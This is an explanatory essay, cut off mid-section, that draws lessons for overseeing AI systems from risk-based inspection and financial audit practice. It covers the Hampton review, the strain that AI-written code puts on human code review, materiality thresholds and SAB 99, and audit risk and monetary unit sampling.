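# Lessons for AI oversight from risk-based inspection and audit materiality

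## Why can no overseer check everything?

Risk-based inspection means choosing what to check, how often and how deeply according to the expected harm of leaving it unchecked. In accounting, materiality is the point at which an error is large or serious enough to change the decision of someone relying on the work. Overseers need both ideas because they have far fewer people than things to check. A team of auditors has a few months to review a company's millions of transactions, and a drug regulator is responsible for drugs made in factories on several continents. People who oversee AI systems now face the same shortage, but more severely, and auditors and regulators have had decades to work out how to handle it.

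### Audit, inspection and supervision

An audit tests a claim. A company might claim that it made a profit of £40 million last year, and the auditor gathers evidence on whether outsiders can rely on that claim. An inspection examines a site or an object, such as a restaurant kitchen or a jet engine. Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm. The supervisor reads the firm's reports, questions its managers and comes back next quarter to see what they did. The checked party is the company, bank, airline, factory or AI developer being audited, inspected or supervised.

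The boundaries between inspection, supervision and audit are loose. Supervisors carry out inspections, and inspectors spend much of a visit reading records, which are themselves claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for the most capable AI systems to cover both outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its practices against standards. They also want something close to supervision alongside the periodic audit, because developers change their systems constantly and a conclusion that was correct at the time of the audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

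Four established regimes supply most of the material on how to check a little and learn a lot:

- Financial auditors are private accounting firms that test whether a company's published accounts are free of material errors. The company being audited pays them.
- Bank supervisors are public officials, in the United States partly at the Federal Reserve, who watch over banks year-round and can order them to change how they manage their risks.
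- Aviation authorities license airlines and repair shops and inspect how they work. The airlines' and repairers' own staff do most of the hands-on checking of aircraft.
- Drug regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, inspect the factories that make medicines, many of them abroad, and can keep a factory's products off the market.

### Risk as likelihood times consequence

In ordinary speech a "risky" business is one that will probably break the rules. Regulators mean something else. The OECD (2021), an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on policy, defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with the harm's potential magnitude and severity. In its simplest form that is a multiplication:

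$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{consequence}$$

The OECD's toolkit for inspectorates adds a warning that follows directly: "high risk" is very different from "high likelihood of violation".

An invented town has 10 fireworks warehouses, 90 stationery shops and one inspector with time for 20 visits a year. Each warehouse has a 10% chance of developing a fault that would do £1 million of damage, so its expected harm is £100,000 a year. Each shop has a 20% chance of a fault that would do £500 of damage, so its expected harm is £100. Suppose each visit finds and fixes any fault. If the inspector treats all premises alike, she visits two warehouses and 18 shops and prevents about £202,000 of expected harm. If she visits all ten warehouses and ten shops, she prevents about £1 million. An inspector who tried to find as many violations as possible would visit only shops, because they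 are twice as likely to have a fault.

This calculation works from figures the inspector already knows. Real inspectors have to estimate them from the nature of the activity, the size of the operation, who lives nearby and the site's past record, and a bad estimate leads them to visit the wrong sites.

According to the OECD toolkit, courts and officials in a number of countries read the law as requiring full enforcement of every rule, with no discretion over whom to visit. Inspectors in those countries still cannot visit everyone, so they check what time and staff allow, and nobody has to explain why they leave out the rest.

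### From fixed cycles to risk

For much of the twentieth century, regulators usually inspected on a timetable, visiting every site of a given type once every set number of months. The United Kingdom's move away from this approach is unusually well documented because in 2004 the government asked a businessman, Philip Hampton, to review the whole system. In *Reducing administrative burdens*, Hampton (2005) counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than 3 million inspections a year. The country had 2.4 million businesses with premises.

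Inspectors missed many high-risk premises because they spent so many visits on low-risk ones. In 2002–03 local trading standards officers, who enforce consumer law, reached only 60% of the premises they classed as high-risk, in about 35,000 inspections, but made more than 70,000 inspections of low-risk premises. The law required the Environment Agency to visit every licensed waste site at least quarterly, and it visited some low-risk sites even more often, including a pet cemetery it inspected eight times a year.

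The Gaming Board's policy was to inspect each casino 12 times a year, but in 1998–99 the actual number ranged from 14 to 42. The board had also introduced a deeper "major review" for casinos that looked risky, but carried out hardly any because inspectors rarely reported anything seriously wrong. It responded by inspecting London casinos more often and trying out a scheme to give every casino a major review at least once every five years.

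Hampton's best-known illustration concerns weights and measures. Officers tested 22% of the measures used to serve alcohol, about 370,000, and found 2% inaccurate. They tested 10% of traders' weights, 18,600 in all, and found 6% inaccurate. Hampton calculated that testing 5% of the alcohol measures and 20% of the weights would have meant a quarter of a million fewer inspections.

At constant error rates, however, the recommended split would have found roughly 3,900 faulty items instead of 8,500. Inspections would fall by about two-thirds and discoveries by a little over half, so each inspection would find more faults on average, but more faults would stay in use. The argument still holds because risk depends on the harm an error does as well as its likelihood. Most alcohol measures, Hampton noted, are designed to fail in the customer's favour, so the errors that officers would miss do little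 harm. The government had also asked for ways to reduce the burden on business without lowering standards, so avoiding an inspection counted as a benefit in itself, which it would not for an overseer concerned only with catching errors.

The review's central recommendation was that every regulator should base its work on a comprehensive risk assessment, with "no inspection" taking place "without a reason". Hampton estimated that this could remove up to a third of inspections. The Environment Agency had already adopted a risk assessment for waste sites and cut its visits from 125,000 a year to 84,000, after criticism from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Of the 63 national regulators, 36 said they already used risk assessment to some degree, though only 25 practised what Hampton called earned autonomy, meaning fewer visits or lighter reporting for good performers.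 The government accepted all 35 recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*. The National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008) examined how five regulators had put them into practice.

### More AI work than people can read

A single AI system can write code for a bank, draft a lease clause, summarise a patient's notes and propose an experiment within the same hour. Each output needs a different expert to check it. The system also performs well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder, so a sound lease clause is poor evidence that the patient summary is sound.

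The strain on reviewers is easiest to measure in software, because the tools that store code also log who looked at each change. Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed batch of changes that a colleague reads before it joins the shared code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

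*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how this affects review. It follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold.

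| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the shares of changes that people did and did not look at by the growth in volume suggests that they looked at more than twice as many changes as before, while the number they did not look at grew roughly ninefold. It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that reversals are a coarse measure, which misses many defects and anything that takes months to surface.

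One company with unlimited AI budgets can't represent a whole industry, but broader data show the same pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents, which carry out whole programming tasks by themselves, made coding more productive without a matching rise in finished software. Review was the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

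Some evidence points the other way. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), people review a smaller share of pull requests from AI agents than from humans, but the share for agents has been rising while the share for humans has held steady. Bodkin and colleagues likewise found that, across open-source AI projects, about 80% of changes without detectable AI use still received a human review, the same as in early 2024. However, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with traceable AI use. Fewer comments per line could mean that the code is cleaner or wordier, but given how much more code each person now submits, it is more likely that reviewers still open the file and read it less closely.

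Researchers have long worried about how to supervise a system whose work is too difficult for its supervisors to judge, a problem they call scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work may defeat human oversight well before its difficulty does. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Handing review to another AI, as the company that He and colleagues studied did on a large scale, may relieve people less than hoped. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company and found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Perhaps the most overloaded teams were the quickest to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit. One of the strategies that developers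 there rated most useful was saving reviewers' attention for the concerns that matter most.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has built a system that follows that advice. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' changes roughly doubled in length within a year, and that each developer submitted 51% more of them. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta's engineers therefore gave every change a risk score, for which a machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause a failure in live services. A change that scores low enough and passes several further automatic checks can go live with no human review. The cut-off depends on the source of the change. The safest half can qualify when they come from trusted automated tools with a clean record, while the default for changes written by people is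 the safest 5%.

By the time of the paper, the system had deployed more than 331,000 changes, which caused failures at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This comparison overstates the system's performance because the system had selected those changes for being safe. It also doesn't show whether human reviewers would have caught what the automatic checks missed.

### Interception and estimation

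An overseer can check work to intercept individual errors before they do harm, or to estimate how good the work is overall and decide how far to trust the part that nobody read. These two aims call for different choices of what to check.

Take 10,000 AI-written summaries of patients' notes, of which 5%, or 500, contain a serious error. If a doctor draws *n* of them at random, and a share *p* of the whole is faulty, the chance that she meets at least one faulty summary is

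$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 5%, reading 45 summaries gives the doctor a 90% chance of finding at least one error, and reading 90 gives her a 99% chance. Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan a different sort of check, interviews that test whether AI researchers understand the work they have approved. A small sample works well for estimating the error rate. If the doctor reads 90 summaries and finds nothing wrong, she has strong grounds to believe that the true rate is below 5%, and 90 would work almost as well for a million summaries. But the sample is close to useless for intercepting errors, because on average she will catch only four or five of the 500, and the rest will go into patients' files.

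To catch more errors with the same effort, an overseer has to look where errors are likely and costly, and a risk score helps her find those places. Adams and colleagues describe a setting of Meta's score that flags 10% of code changes and catches 60% of those that would cause a failure. Reviewers who read only the flagged tenth would stop far more harmful changes than reviewers who read a random tenth. They would also get a badly distorted idea of the code as a whole, because harmful changes are six times as common in the flagged group as among all changes. If the score consistently missed some kind of harmful change, reading the flagged tenth would not reveal it.

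To address this difficulty, Hampton's review asked regulators to always keep a small element of random inspection, partly so that a business tempted to break the law knows a visit is possible, and partly to test whether the risk assessment is right. But most random visits go to places where the inspector expects to find nothing, and on a fixed budget each one replaces a visit to somewhere more dangerous.

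## How do financial auditors decide which errors matter?

An auditor who approves a company's accounts vouches for them only "in all material respects", so some errors can remain. The auditor has to decide which errors would mislead readers. The principle comes from law and accounting standards. Auditors use it to set monetary thresholds before they test anything, and then judge the errors they find by both size and nature.

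### The reasonable investor

The American legal test for materiality comes from a lawsuit over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies recommended the deal to shareholders in a joint statement. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over omissions from the statement, including the fact that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board. An appeals court ruled for Northway, reasoning that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider the missing facts important.

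The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). The justices worried that if shareholders could sue over anything they might care about, managers would protect themselves by disclosing everything and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court therefore adopted a stricter test, under which a missing fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would consider it important to their vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information that shareholders have, but it need not change their vote.

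The statement had already disclosed National's 34% stake, its five nominees and their jobs at National. Given those disclosures, the chairman's second title was not so obviously important that a judge could rule on it without a trial. The Court added that the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law if it had left out the stake and the nominees. Whether a fact is material therefore depends on what else the reader knows.

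The Court has since refused to replace this test with simpler rules. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it extended the test to securities fraud and rejected the idea that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. In 2011, it also rejected a drug manufacturer's argument that reports of side effects matter to investors only when they are statistically significant (the law firm Proskauer, *Supreme Court rejects bright lines materiality test*).

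Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 320. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, publishes the British version, *ISA (UK) 320* (2025). Under this standard, errors are material if they could reasonably be expected, alone or together, to influence the economic decisions of people using the accounts. The auditor considers the needs of users as a group, not those particular to any individual. The auditor may assume that users know something about business and accounting, read the accounts with care and understand that auditors work to a materiality threshold.

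### From a principle to a number

A hypothetical furniture maker expects to make £10 million in profit before tax this year. Its auditor first chooses a benchmark, the figure that users of the accounts watch most closely. For a commercial company, this is usually profit before tax. A charity's auditor might use total spending, which tends to be steadier than donations, and a pension scheme's auditor might use the value of its investments.

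Profit is an awkward benchmark for materiality when it swings from year to year. ICAEW's *Materiality in the audit of financial statements* (2017), a guide from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that a business with billions in sales can come close to breaking even. If its auditor set the materiality threshold as a percentage of that small profit, they would have to look for tiny errors. Auditors can instead average several years' profits, leave out exceptional items or switch to a benchmark such as revenue.

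The auditor then applies a percentage. ISA 320 gives only two examples, 5% of profit before tax for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or spending for a non-profit organisation, and leaves the choice to professional judgment. At 5%, the furniture maker's overall materiality is £500,000. Some items need a lower figure because readers care about smaller errors in them. In one of ICAEW's examples, a company with overall materiality of £140,000 has a threshold of £5,000 for dealings with related parties (people with close ties to the company, such as its directors).

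Auditors plan their work around a figure lower than overall materiality, called performance materiality. This allows for smaller errors that together exceed £500,000 and for errors that the tests miss. ICAEW puts the usual range at 50% of overall materiality for a high-risk company to 75% for a low-risk one. The furniture maker has reliable controls and few past errors, so its auditor chooses 75%.

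The last figure is the "clearly trivial" threshold, below which auditors do not have to record errors. ICAEW says auditors usually set it at up to 5% of overall materiality.

| Threshold | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of £10 million | £500,000 |
| Performance materiality | 75% of £500,000 | £375,000 |
| Clearly trivial | 5% of £500,000 | £25,000 |

Auditors use performance materiality to decide which balances to examine and how closely. Suppose the furniture maker lists £300,000 of prepayments, which are bills such as rent that it has paid in advance. Even if the whole balance were fictitious, the error would be below £375,000, so the auditor may do nothing. If the balance were £430,000, the auditor might compare it with the amount implied by the company's contracts. If it were £900,000, the auditor would probably test individual payments. This reasoning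 protects only against overstatement. A company that records £300,000 of debts might owe £3 million, and the auditor couldn't tell from the recorded figure.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose the auditor finds four errors, each of which makes profit look higher than it was.

| Error | Profit overstated by |
|---|---|
| Unsold stock valued too highly | £170,000 |
| January sales recorded in December | £130,000 |
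| Supplier invoices left out | £100,000 |
| Customer debts overstated | £120,000 |
| **Total** | **£520,000** |

No single error reaches even performance materiality, but together they exceed £500,000, so the accounts are materially wrong.

The auditor arrives at these figures in different ways. The early sales and the missing invoices are mistakes that anyone can verify. The stock figure is a disagreement over an estimate. The auditor thinks the company should have written off between £400,000 and £500,000 of outdated furniture, but the company wrote off only £230,000. The error is the difference between £230,000 and £400,000, the nearer end of the auditor's range. The figure for customer debts comes from a sample. The auditor checked a tenth of the debts by value, found £12,000 of overstatement and assumed that the rest were wrong at the same rate. On its own, the £12,000 would have fallen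 below the clearly trivial line.

Managers will usually correct the clear mistakes. They are harder to persuade about the customer debts, because nobody can say which of the unchecked ones are wrong. If they fix only the sales and the invoices, £290,000 of error remains. The auditor can accept that, because it leaves a margin of £210,000 for errors that nobody found. If £480,000 remained, the auditor would have to test more debts or ask the company to check them itself.

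Errors below the trivial line can add up as well. Twenty-one errors of £24,000 in the same direction come to £504,000, and the auditor would have recorded none of them. ICAEW therefore advises a lower line for companies with a history of frequent mistakes. Errors can also build up over time. A company that overvalues its stock by a further £200,000 each year will have overstated it by £600,000 after three years.

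The thresholds can also change during the audit. If the furniture maker loses a large customer and its profit falls to £6 million, overall materiality, at 5% of profit, falls to £300,000 and performance materiality to £225,000. The auditor must then consider whether the work already done is enough. The £300,000 of prepayments that seemed safe to skip now exceeds performance materiality, and the £290,000 of uncorrected errors is just below overall materiality.

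### Why size is not enough

By the late 1990s, many American companies and auditors were treating errors below 5% as too small to matter. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, accused some companies of exploiting this threshold. "They intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling," he said in a speech quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. He said that these companies, when challenged, answered that the amounts were immaterial.

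The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). It opens with a company whose errors inflate its net income by 4%. The managers and the auditor wave the errors through because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff accept 5% as a first step, but write that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They then list circumstances in which a small error may well be material, including when it:

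- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in the trend of earnings;
- hides a failure to meet stock analysts' forecasts;
- keeps the company within the terms of a loan or a regulation;
- raises managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

Suppose the furniture maker's directors receive a bonus only if profit reaches £10 million, and true profit is £9.97 million. An error that overstates profit by £30,000 would secure the bonus. The error is only 0.3% of profit, barely above the level auditors treat as trivial, but a shareholder would want to know about it.

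Auditors also consider how precisely a figure can be measured. A company can count its unpaid bills almost exactly but can only guess the cost of losing a lawsuit, so an error that would be serious in the first figure may be negligible in the second. Material errors still matter when they cancel each other out. If a company materially overstates both its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading.

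The SEC staff are strictest about deliberate errors. Managers who shift profits by an amount just short of the threshold presumably believe the shift will matter to investors, and the staff treat that belief as evidence that it does. A deliberate misstatement can also break the law on keeping accurate records even when it is immaterial.

Auditors cannot fully apply this guidance when they plan. ISA 320 says it is not practicable to design tests to catch every error that would be material only because of its nature. Auditors instead search by size, then apply the longer list of considerations to the errors they find. An auditor who finds the £30,000 error should treat it as serious, but a search designed around £375,000 may well miss it.

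When the SEC's investor advisory committee discussed the bulletin in its 25th year, experts saw no need for new guidance, though some thought people needed better training in applying the current guidance, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024).

### Judgment or habit?

Standard-setters describe materiality as a matter of professional judgment, but critics suspect that auditors mostly use 5%. This can be checked in the UK, where auditors have to publish their thresholds. Fernandes (2025), in the master's thesis *Materiality Level in Auditing*, collected 2,373 audit reports from 2015 to 2022 on companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Auditors based materiality on some measure of profit before tax in 65% of the reports and on assets in 24%. Barros (2024), in an earlier thesis with the same title,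 used a smaller version of the same data. The average percentage of profit before tax was between 4.7% and 5.0% at each of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit more than nine in ten of these companies.

Averages this close across four competing firms and hundreds of different companies look like habit. According to ICAEW, regulators regularly complain that auditors take an "unthinking" approach and always choose the top of their firm's permitted range. Performance materiality shows a similar pattern. FRC's *Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits* covers 396 reports issued in 2021. The most common choice was 75% of overall materiality, the usual figure for a low-risk company, but one firm chose 50% in more than a third of its reports. The simpler explanation is that firms have different practices, though this firm's clients may have been unusually risky.

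Auditors use much more discretion in choosing the benchmark. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, 2022) covers the reports on 328 FTSE 350 companies for 2015. For 160 of them, the auditor used an adjusted profit as the benchmark, usually one that left out certain gains or costs. The adjustment raised the threshold in 128 of those cases.

The most striking example is Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, which reported a profit before tax of £160 million. Its auditor removed about £1.3 billion of gains and losses, citing swings in the value of currency contracts and other derivatives, and took 4.5% of the resulting £1,466 million. That gave a threshold of £66 million, where the same percentage of the reported profit would have given £7.2 million. The auditor had a reasonable case, since such swings have little to do with the size of the engine business. If one-off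 items are more often losses than gains, there is also an innocent explanation for some of the general tendency of adjustments to raise thresholds. But for 69 companies the auditors removed recurring items, in some cases interest or depreciation, which are hard to dismiss as noise. Moving from 4% to 5% raises a threshold by a quarter, whereas Rolls-Royce's change of benchmark raised it ninefold. A reader who wants to know how strict an audit was should therefore look at the benchmark before the percentage.

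It is less clear whether auditors tighten their thresholds when a company looks riskier. Fernandes tested whether they changed overall materiality after a fall in revenue or operating profit, and found no link. The test was weak because it used only 530 observations from 2017 to 2019 and counted a 1% fall the same as a 50% fall. Overall materiality may also be the wrong threshold to test, because it depends on what users of the accounts need to know. Under ICAEW's guide, auditors respond to risk by lowering performance materiality instead.

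A change of auditor offers another test, because a newcomer knows the company less well and so might be more cautious. Fernandes found that most new auditors kept the old threshold, and that those who changed it lowered it more often than they raised it. Barros found that 46% raised it and 29% lowered it. The disagreement probably comes from the data. Barros took the figures for 2017 to 2021 from another student and added 2016 and 2022. In the two added years, 42 of 65 new auditors kept the old threshold, compared with only 6 of 130 in the five years between. Auditors are unlikely to have changed their behaviour so abruptly twice, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things, perhaps percentages in one and pounds in the other.

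There is better evidence that the level of the threshold matters. Goh, Lee and colleagues found in *Auditor Materiality Threshold and Audit Quality* (2023) that UK companies whose auditors set lower thresholds had more reliable accounts on several measures. For instance, these companies were less likely to report profits that only just met analysts' forecasts. Dwyer and colleagues cite American research linking higher thresholds to fewer audit hours, lower fees and, in extreme cases, more accounts that companies later had to correct. These findings do not prove that lowering a threshold would improve an audit, because careful auditors may set low thresholds and also do better work for other reasons.

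Allowing judgment can also make a standard less strict. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines letters between the SEC and companies that had found errors in their accounts. In most cases, managers argued that the error was immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. The SEC's staff had told companies to consider more than percentages so that they would not overlook small errors, but managers used the same discretion to excuse large ones. The SEC had chosen to question these cases, so they probably overstate how often this happens.

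### Should investors see the threshold?

Before the FRC changed its rules in 2013, British investors learned only whether a company had passed its audit. The FRC made auditors disclose their materiality threshold and explain how they had applied it, so that investors could see how the auditor had reached that verdict. Among 58 regulators, Dwyer and colleagues knew of only one other, in the Netherlands, that required this. The international board that writes the ISAs and the US audit regulator both considered the idea and rejected it. Some of the people they consulted feared that a published figure would make materiality look like a matter of size alone, and others feared that it would confuse readers.

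The experimental evidence supports the second fear, though accounts of it conflict. A higher threshold means a less thorough audit, so it should make investors more cautious. Dwyer and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment by Christensen and others, investors invested more when the auditor disclosed a higher threshold. Barros says the same experiment found no robust effect. On either account, the investors did not use the figure as the FRC intended.

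Auditors also leave out much of what a reader would need. In four-fifths of the cases where they excluded items from profit, they did not state the amounts in the audit report. The University of Southampton, whose researchers worked on the FRC's study of 2021 reports, says the study arose from concern that audit reports had become too long and standardised to help anyone make a decision.

Disclosing materiality thresholds is still useful, even if few investors read them. Without disclosure, outsiders could not have discovered that Rolls-Royce's auditor used a threshold of £66 million, or that using adjusted benchmarks usually raises the threshold.

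The other objection is that dishonest managers can use a published threshold to work out how much they can misstate without being caught. The companies Levitt complained about didn't need a published threshold, because everyone in the business knew the 5% rule. Managers can also learn a lot from the errors their auditor asks them to correct. Performance materiality is more sensitive, and British audit reports now disclose it too. If the furniture maker's managers read that last year's figure was £375,000, they have a fair idea of how large a fictitious prepayment they could record this year without the auditor asking to see the invoice.

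## How do auditors decide how much to test?

The furniture maker's auditor uses the £375,000 threshold to decide which balances are large enough to need testing. The number of invoices to check within a balance depends instead on how sure the auditor wants to be and how many errors the company's own staff would already have caught.

### The audit risk model

Auditors work with three risks. Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error before counting any safeguard. Control risk is the chance that the company's own safeguards, which auditors call controls, miss a serious error. A typical control is a rule that a second clerk must match every invoice to a delivery note. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss the error. A serious error survives into the published accounts only if it occurs and both sets of checks miss it, so auditors multiply the three:

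$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

Inherent and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk is the auditor's to choose, because it falls as they test more. Having settled on an acceptable audit risk, they solve for it:

$$\text{detection risk} = \frac{\text{audit risk}}{\text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk}}$$

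Suppose customers owe the furniture maker £10 million. The auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the most cautious assumption. The amount of testing then depends on the controls. The sample sizes below come from a method explained later in this section.

| Serious errors that controls catch | Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Customer debts to test |
|---|---|---|---|
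| 9 in 10 | 10% | 50% | 19 |
| 7 in 10 | 30% | 17% | 48 |
| Half | 50% | 10% | 62 |
| None | 100% | 5% | 80 |

Auditors must test more when controls are weaker, though not in proportion to the risk. Each doubling of control risk adds 18 or 19 debts to the sample, whether the risk rises from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 100%.

The allowed detection risks follow an appendix to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The appendix splits detection risk in two because auditors may first make a broader check, such as comparing total debts with the year's sales and looking into any gap, before they test individual debts. If controls catch half of all serious errors and the comparison would miss 30% of the rest, the tests of individual debts can miss a third of those that remain and still keep the overall risk at 5%, since 0.05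 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33. The auditor then needs to test only 30 debts.

Auditors may not rely on controls they haven't tested. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2025), the British version of the international standard on assessing risk, requires an auditor who doesn't plan to test controls to assess the risk as if there were none. Testing a control means checking a sample of the occasions when staff should have applied it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks 60 occasions, finds no lapses and concludes that the control probably fails less than 5% of the time. The same calculation the doctor used for patient summaries gives about 95% confidence in this conclusion.

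Auditors cannot replace this test by checking invoices and finding no errors. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), which covers how auditors respond to the risks they have assessed, does not count a lack of errors in a balance as evidence that the controls over it work. The clerks may have made no mistakes that year, even if the controls were weak.

Applied literally, the model could justify doing no direct testing or analysis. If inherent risk and control risk were both 20%, their product would be 4%, below the 5% target. The FRC rules this out by requiring some direct testing or analysis of every material balance, whatever the assessed risk. An earlier edition of the standard, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 330 The auditor's responses to assessed risks*, explains that the auditor's risk assessment is a judgment and so may not identify every risk.

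### Significant risks

Auditors must also give special treatment to the riskiest parts of the accounts, which ISA 315 calls significant risks. They identify these by considering how likely an error is and how large it could be. Cash at a supermarket is likely to be misstated because people steal it, but each shop holds so little that the auditor would be unlikely to call it a significant risk. Goodwill, the extra amount a company once paid for businesses beyond the value of their separate assets, is more likely to qualify when the company is negotiating to sell a division. The company may have to write the goodwill down, and the sum could be large and depends on judgment, while managers have reasons to prefer one answer. An unlikely error can also rank high if it would be large enough.

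The auditor makes this assessment before considering controls, so a company can't remove a risk from the list by having good controls. The *First-Time Implementation Guide* from the board that writes the ISAs lists the separate assessment of inherent and control risk among the changes in the 2019 revision of ISA 315. The revision also introduced a "spectrum of inherent risk", with significant risks near its upper end. The auditor judges where that upper end begins, but standards on fraud and related parties make some risks significant automatically.

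Once a risk is on the list, the auditor must test for it specifically. The furniture maker's list would probably include the value of outdated stock, because that value depends on a guess about what customers will pay. The auditor has to examine individual items as well as overall trends, unless they rely on the company's controls over that risk, in which case they must test those controls this year. For lesser risks, they can reuse control test results from earlier audits if nothing relevant has changed and they retest at least every third audit.

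Sometimes auditors have to test a company's systems as well as individual items. A telephone company, for example, bills for millions of calls that leave no paper trail, so an auditor can't establish its revenue from the bills alone and has to test the systems that record the calls.

### Sampling pounds instead of invoices

To test the furniture maker's debts, the auditor must convert a detection risk into a number of items to check. Ordinary survey statistics work badly because most debts are correct. A sample often contains no errors, and the usual formula then puts the margin of error at zero. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review of the field from National Academies Press, reprints a calculation by Frost and Tamura for accounts in which 1% of items are overstated. With samples of 100, the true error exceeded the calculated upper limit 48.5% of the time, rather than the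 intended 2.5%.

In 1963 Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, described a method that avoids this problem. He had developed it with Frederick Stephan, a Princeton statistician. The method, which became known as monetary unit sampling, treats the £10 million of debts as ten million separate pounds, each with the same chance of selection.

The auditor first sets the tolerable misstatement, the most error they will accept in this group of items. Under the FRC's sampling standard, *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), it can equal performance materiality or be lower. Here the auditor uses the full £375,000 and expects to find no errors.

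If £375,000 of the £10 million is false, then 3.75% of the pounds are false. Call that share *p*. The chance that a sample of *n* pounds contains no false ones is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%, the allowed detection risk when controls are worthless. Setting the two equal gives

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad np = -\ln(0.05) \approx 3.00$$

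Auditors call this figure of 3 the confidence factor. It means that a sample has to be large enough to contain three false pounds on average if the error is as big as the auditor can tolerate. The sample size is therefore

$$n = \frac{3.00 \times £10{,}000{,}000}{£375{,}000} = 80$$

If controls catch half of all serious errors, the allowed detection risk is 10%. The factor is then −ln(0.10), or 2.30, and the sample falls from 80 debts to 62. The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so the sample would be the same size whether the company had 1,000 customers or 100,000.

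To draw the 80 pounds, the auditor:

1. lists the debts and keeps a running total up to £10 million;
2. divides £10 million by 80, which gives a sampling interval of £125,000;
3. picks a random starting point between 1 and 125,000, say the 40,000th pound;
4. selects every 125,000th pound after that, so the next are numbers 165,000, 290,000 and 415,000;
5. examines the whole of each debt that contains a selected pound, for example by asking the customer to confirm it.

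The start of the list might look like this.

| Customer | Debt | Running total | Selected pounds | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | £30,000 | None | 24% |
| B | £90,000 | £120,000 | 40,000th | 72% |
| C | £20,000 | £140,000 | None | 16% |
| D | £310,000 | £450,000 | 165,000th, 290,000th, 415,000th | 100% |
| E | £5,000 | £455,000 | None | 4% |
| F | £100,000 | £555,000 | 540,000th | 80% |

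A debt's chance of selection is its size divided by the interval. Customer D owes more than £125,000, so it will be selected whatever the starting point. Because D accounts for three of the 80 selected pounds, the auditor examines fewer than 80 customers. Debts recorded at zero have no chance of selection, so the auditor has to look at them separately.

If all the selected debts are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that debts are overstated by no more than £375,000. This holds even if the errors are partial. If customers owe half of what the books show, £750,000 of recorded debts must be wrong to produce a £375,000 overstatement. A sample is more likely to include some of that £750,000 than some of £375,000 in debts that don't exist.

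Auditors can also divide a balance into strata, groups of similar items that they sample separately. They might put long-overdue invoices in their own stratum, because customers are less likely to pay them. The results for each stratum apply only to that stratum, so a clean sample of recent invoices is no evidence about the overdue ones.

### What one error does

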